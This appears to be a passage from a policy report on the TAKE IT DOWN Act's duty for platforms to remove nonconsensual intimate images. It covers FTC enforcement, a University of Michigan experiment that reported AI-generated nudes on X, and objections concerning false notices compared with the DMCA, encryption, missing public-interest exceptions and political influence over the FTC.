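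No FTC lawsuit or penalty under the removal duty was publicly known by early December 2026. In September the agency was still inviting reports, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October the FTC sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service, and a federal court temporarily halted its activities. But that case is about misleading customers into believing the service would identify the criminals and end the attacks, not about a platform that failed to remove images.

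The FTC often investigates for more than six months before it sues, so six months without a case is not strong evidence of weak enforcement. Reed Smith reported that the agency was hiring staff with the skills to support enforcement, but experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* raised questions about whether it had the resources and which cases it would pursue.

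### Whether a legal duty makes platforms faster

The best evidence that it might is an experiment that University of Michigan researchers ran on X before the Act became law. Li and colleagues used AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the women resembled no real person. They made 50 posts from ten new accounts, posting each picture ten times. Posing as the women shown, they reported 25 posts as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity.

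X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the 25 reported as nonconsensual nudity during the three-week observation period. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the pictures reported for copyright, while the other five accounts faced no consequences. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. A platform that still left duplicates up in this way would now risk breaking the Act's rule on copies.

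The two groups of reports differed in more than their legal backing. The copyright reports contained a longer legal statement, because X had answered a brief one by asking for more information. The copyright form required a street address and a link to the original picture, while the nudity form asked for official identification. The researchers also tested only one platform and only pictures of young white women. But differences in paperwork alone can't easily explain a result of 25 to 0. Qiwei Li, the lead author, concluded that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies", as Hindi reported in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026).

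The new law may not work as well as copyright law does. Copyright owners can sue a platform themselves, and a platform that ignores their notices risks losing its protection against damages that Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls "potentially ruinous". Only the FTC can enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty. If platforms come to think that it rarely will, they will have much less reason to remove content quickly.

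Since the duty took effect, published checks have mostly tested whether platforms have a reporting form. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three rounds of checks on 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, Indicator had found a way to report intimate deepfakes on every one except Apple's App Store. The duty may not apply there, because an app store may not be mainly a forum for user content. X had added an option that mentions the Act by name. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, contrary to the FTC's advice. Meta told Indicator that it had already complied for several months, but gave no removal times.

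Even a working form can be hard to use. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on seven platforms between February and May 2026, mostly before enforcement began, and found them onerous and unclear. They also criticise the practice of hiding a reported picture only from the person who reported it, which would not satisfy a duty to remove it. Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 victims who had found reporting hostile, opaque and ineffective (*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, 2025). The Act should help with ignored reports, but Qiwei Li points out that victims still have to search for their own images and report again whenever one appears on another site.

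Outsiders cannot yet tell how often platforms meet the deadline. The Act does not require platforms to publish removal figures, and the FTC is not known to have released a count of complaints. Techdirt has called on platforms to add the numbers to their transparency reports. Useful figures would include how many requests each platform received, how many it refused and how long removal took. Researchers could repeat the Michigan experiment with X's new form to test directly whether the Act has changed anything.

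## Objections to the removal duty: false notices, encryption and selective enforcement

The 48-hour deadline limits how long platforms can stall, but it also leaves them little time to check whether a request is genuine. In February 2025, twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Authors Guild and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), raised objections with senators in CDT's *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). They warned that the duty would lead platforms to remove lawful material and would threaten private messaging. They shared the bill's aim and asked for amendments, but Congress passed the removal duty without those changes.

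### Lawful images and the missing exceptions

To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. A removal request does not have to address this. Under section 3, it is enough that the image is intimate, shows an identifiable person and was published without that person's consent. The section also lacks the criminal part's exceptions for medical, scientific and educational uses, court proceedings and reports of unwelcome conduct.

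Suppose a human rights group posts a photograph of guards humiliating naked prisoners, and one prisoner's face is visible. The group has probably committed no crime, because the abuse of prisoners is plainly a matter of public concern. But section 3 contains no exception that would let a platform keep the picture up after receiving a request in the prisoner's name. The prisoner may well want it gone, and that wish deserves weight, but section 3 doesn't let the platform weigh it against anything else, including the public interest.

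Satire raises a similar problem. The forgery offences exclude obvious fakes, but section 3, which creates the removal duty, never uses the term "digital forgery". If the duty covers fakes, as the FTC believes, it may also cover ones that fool nobody. The Congressional Research Service says a court could instead conclude from the missing term that the duty does not cover fakes at all. That reading would defeat much of the law's purpose and seems less likely.

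In a February 2025 post, EFF claimed that the removal duty could apply to "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content". Slade Bond, a former Justice Department official, called this a misunderstanding in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memo to House members on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bond is right that section 4 gives "intimate visual depiction" the same meaning throughout the Act, so the removal duty in section 3 does not cover a picture of a couple kissing or someone in a swimsuit.

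Bond also argues that the 2022 statute, from which Congress took the definition, has exceptions for matters of public concern and for commercial pornography. This argument fails because the TAKE IT DOWN Act borrows only the definition, which is in subsection (a) of that statute. The exceptions are in subsection (b)(4), where they limit the right to sue. Bond's footnotes cite the two subsections separately.

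But the coalition overstated its case on pornography. Section 3 covers only nonconsensual publication, so it does not apply to a film that a performer agreed to have published. The difficult requests will come from people who say they later withdrew their consent, or that someone used an image in a way they never agreed to. ZwillGen lists both among the disputes on which the Act gives platforms little guidance.

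The absence of some exceptions from section 3 also helps victims. The criminal part may exempt a man who posts a sex video of himself with a former girlfriend. Section 3 has no such exception, so she can have the video removed even if he escapes prosecution. Congress could solve most of the problem by adding a public-concern test to section 3 without copying the other exceptions. Moderators would still have to apply that test within 48 hours, and some abusers would claim that their posts were news.

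### Whether the Constitution allows compulsory removal

No court appears to have ruled on whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment. Bond argues that it would survive even strict scrutiny, because each new publication injures the victim again and punishing the first publisher does not remove the image from the internet. Bond adds that NCII suppresses speech, because people who fear exposure share less in private and victims often withdraw from social media. These are good reasons to have a removal duty, but they do not explain why it should extend to images of public concern.

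Bond's other arguments are weaker. Several of the precedents concern sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect. Bond also says that people widely view NCII as obscenity, which is also unprotected, but supports this with opinion surveys about deepfakes rather than the legal test for obscenity.

In comments added to Miers's article, Goldman contends that the duty overrides a platform's editorial discretion over material that is neither obscene nor child abuse imagery, and that starting the process with a notice does not change this. The Congressional Research Service says the removal duty is the main difference between the Act and the state laws that six high courts upheld, so those rulings offer the duty less support.

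A challenge over one newsworthy photograph would probably be more likely to succeed than a challenge to the whole duty, since most valid requests will concern pictures that add nothing to public debate. Even if a court struck down all of section 3, the criminal offences would survive, because the Act has a severability clause.

### False notices and the comparison with copyright

Someone who wants to suppress a story or damage an adult performer's business could pose as the person in a picture and demand its removal. Copyright takedowns under the DMCA have had a similar problem for years. The DMCA's safeguards against false notices are modest, but Miers and Goldman point out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out nearly all of them.

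| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sworn statement | Sender declares, under penalty of perjury, authority to act for the copyright owner | Signature and statement of good-faith belief, with no oath |
| False notices | Senders can face a lawsuit for knowing misrepresentation | No penalty |
| Counter-notice | Uploader can contest the removal | None |
| Restoration | Legal protection for a service that restores contested material | No procedure |
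| Copies | No duty to search | Reasonable efforts to find known identical copies |
| Refusing a valid notice | Service risks losing its protection from copyright damages | FTC penalties and possibly a criminal charge |
| Repeat uploaders | Service must have a policy of closing their accounts | No rule |

Miers and Goldman also say that the DMCA requires a more precise description of where the material is. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because both laws ask for information "reasonably sufficient" to locate it.

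The DMCA's safeguards are weaker in practice than they appear in the statute. Goldman knows of no perjury prosecution over an exaggerated copyright claim and calls the right to sue over false notices "a complete failure". *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts has since read that right narrowly. The court ruled that a copyright owner may rely on a sincere belief that someone infringed the copyright, even if the belief is unreasonable and self-serving. EFF represents the losing side, the local news outlet Channel 781 News, and plans to appeal.

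False copyright notices have made news articles disappear from search results. In June 2026 someone using the name DRF Corporation told Google that a critical article in the trade publication Press Gazette was copied from a Reddit post. The post was about a different subject, but Google immediately removed the article from its search results and took a few days to restore it. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Google never notified the publication and that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests. One sender can therefore easily file notices in bulk, but this figure doesn't measure what share of DMCA notices are false.

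The same tactic would be harder to use under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a moderator can see at a glance that an article about a casino company contains no nude picture, whereas a copyright claim may need research. People who lawfully post nudity or sexual material are most at risk. Miers names adult performers and LGBTQ+ creators, whose posts platforms already tend to remove too readily.

The Act does little to correct this by shielding platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even if an image turns out to be lawful. Goldman thinks the shield adds almost nothing, because platforms already face little liability for removing users' posts. ZwillGen observes that the shield offers the most certainty in the easiest cases. EFF pointed out in its review of 2025 that nothing protects a platform that keeps a picture up because it suspects a request is dishonest.

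A rough calculation shows that the possible penalty gives platforms a reason to remove pictures even when a request is doubtful. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, and the FTC would win the full $53,088 for every wrongful refusal. Keeping the picture up would then cost the platform about $5,300 on average, or about $53 if the FTC pursued only one wrongful refusal in a hundred. In both cases, removing the picture carries almost no legal risk and takes less time than a proper review.

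No misuse of the Act since May 2026 has become widely known, but it would be hard to spot. The Act does not require platforms to tell uploaders why they removed a picture. Journalists can search a public archive of copyright notices, but a similar archive of requests under this Act could expose the victims. EFF has said it will watch for wrongful removals and press platforms to be open about them.

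Copying the DMCA in full would be a mistake. Once an uploader sent a counter-notice, a deepfake victim would have to sue to keep the nude picture offline, perhaps under a federal statute that may not cover deepfakes. Congress could instead penalise knowingly false requests and let uploaders appeal while the picture stays down. A penalty limited to deliberate lies should not deter many genuine victims.

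### Private messages and encryption

The Act exempts email but not private messages or stored files. Its definition of a covered platform mentions "messages" as a type of user-generated content, and both the FTC's business guide and Ferguson's letter to platforms list messaging services. A legal analysis in the National Law Review suggests the definition may also cover cloud computing. CDT and the other signatories objected that direct messages and cloud storage are more like email than a social network.

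An app with end-to-end encryption scrambles a picture on the sender's phone, using a key that only the devices in the conversation have. The company's servers carry the scrambled file but cannot unscramble it. Ordinary hash matching on the servers doesn't help, because the same picture produces a different scrambled file each time a phone encrypts it with a new key. If the man in the earlier example sent the fake nude of his colleague to friends through such an app, the company could not search its servers for it.

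The coalition called removal in such a case "an impossible obligation". EFF fears that companies will abandon encryption so that they can monitor what users send. A company could instead scan private pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, but the coalition regards such filtering as breaking encryption. A later letter from civil society groups and security experts, CDT's *Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption* (2025), called the duty an "existential threat". EFF adds that victims rely on encrypted services to store evidence and talk to advocates.

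Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had the same concern when the Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, but did not block it. In a statement in the *Congressional Record* (2024), he called the problems "solvable" and regretted that the sponsors had not solved them. He also promised to hold the FTC accountable if it unfairly targeted encrypted services.

The Act's wording gives an encrypted service some defences, though Bond's memo does not discuss encryption. The duty applies only to an image "published on the covered platform". A picture sent to one friend may not count, but the meaning of "publish" is as unsettled here as in the criminal part. The express exemption for email suggests Congress thought the duty might otherwise cover private communications. A narrow reading of "publish" would be worse for victims, because people who pass intimate images around in private might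 then escape the criminal offences as well.

The duty to remove copies is less of a threat to encryption, since it covers only "known identical copies" and a company does not know about copies it cannot see. For the reported picture itself, the FTC would have to show that the company failed to "reasonably comply", and it would be hard to persuade a judge that this means rebuilding an app so that the company can read everyone's messages. The company could still let a recipient forward an abusive picture with a report, and then close the sender's account.

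An encrypted service would therefore have a good chance of winning, though no court appears to have tested its arguments under this Act. Neither the FTC's guide nor Ferguson's letter mentions encryption. The agency could remove much of the doubt by stating that it does not expect companies to search content they cannot read.

The coalition wanted Congress to limit the duty to public forums and exempt encrypted services. These changes would protect private conversations, but the limit to public forums could also exempt an unencrypted private group where thousands of members trade intimate pictures. Exempting only content that the company cannot read would keep the duty in place for such groups.

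### Political influence over the FTC

In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said of the bill, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind," and added that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. EFF's *TAKE IT DOWN Act One Pager* presents the remark as a plan to censor criticism. That reading goes further than his words, because he did not say which posts he would target, and anyone shown in a fake nude may ask for its removal.

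According to Miers, some people linked the remark to an AI video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. The video would not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image, so a request to remove it would be invalid. The more realistic danger is that a platform would remove it anyway to avoid trouble with the government.

The FTC's relationship with the White House makes that danger more plausible. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. Slaughter sued, and that September the Supreme Court allowed him to keep her out of office while it considered the case. Commissioners from the other party can publish dissents when they think the agency is singling out a company for political reasons, and the firings removed that check. In a May 2026 press release the agency called itself "the Trump-Vance FTC", which suggests little distance from the White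 House.

Goldman worries most that the agency could pressure platforms without winning a case. Its investigators could ask a platform for every removal request it had received and question each refusal, and a platform might remove lawful adult material just to avoid such an inquiry. Miers expects smaller sites that serve LGBTQ+ users to be most exposed and sees no reason to believe the agency will pursue Musk's X.

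The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group, feared that platforms on good terms with the administration could ignore victims' reports. The group said it could not support the bill because of this and other problems, according to a Techdirt article quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*.

The FTC's record so far does not confirm these fears. Ferguson's reminder went to X as well as to its competitors, and the first warning letters went to nudify companies. But sending letters takes little effort, and until the agency brings cases, nobody can compare how it treats the president's allies and critics. A well-documented complaint against X would be a useful test. Congress could make victims less dependent on one agency by letting state attorneys general enforce the duty.

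The law's supporters spoke more about the harm of doing nothing than about these objections. Senator Cruz said the law would give victims "the power to reclaim their privacy and dignity", in a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act*. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children led a coalition letter urging the House to act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. Supporters have a strong argument for a removal duty, and many critics would accept a narrower one. But the argument does not answer the objection that a president could influence how the FTC enforces the duty.

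### Lawsuits and proposed amendments

Goldman predicted in 2025 that the major platforms would not challenge the duty in court for fear of provoking Trump. A ruling might then have to wait until the FTC took action against a company with the money and motivation to fight. In July 2026, ZwillGen described judicial interpretation as still to come. xAI filed a free-speech lawsuit that month, but it challenged Minnesota's ban on nudify technology (Masnick, 2026, *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*).

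Efforts to amend the bill in committee failed in 2025, according to EFF, even though Representative Ocasio-Cortez warned the committee that it could be abused. The pending DEFIANCE Act would not add an exception for matters of public concern, a penalty for false requests or protection for encrypted services.
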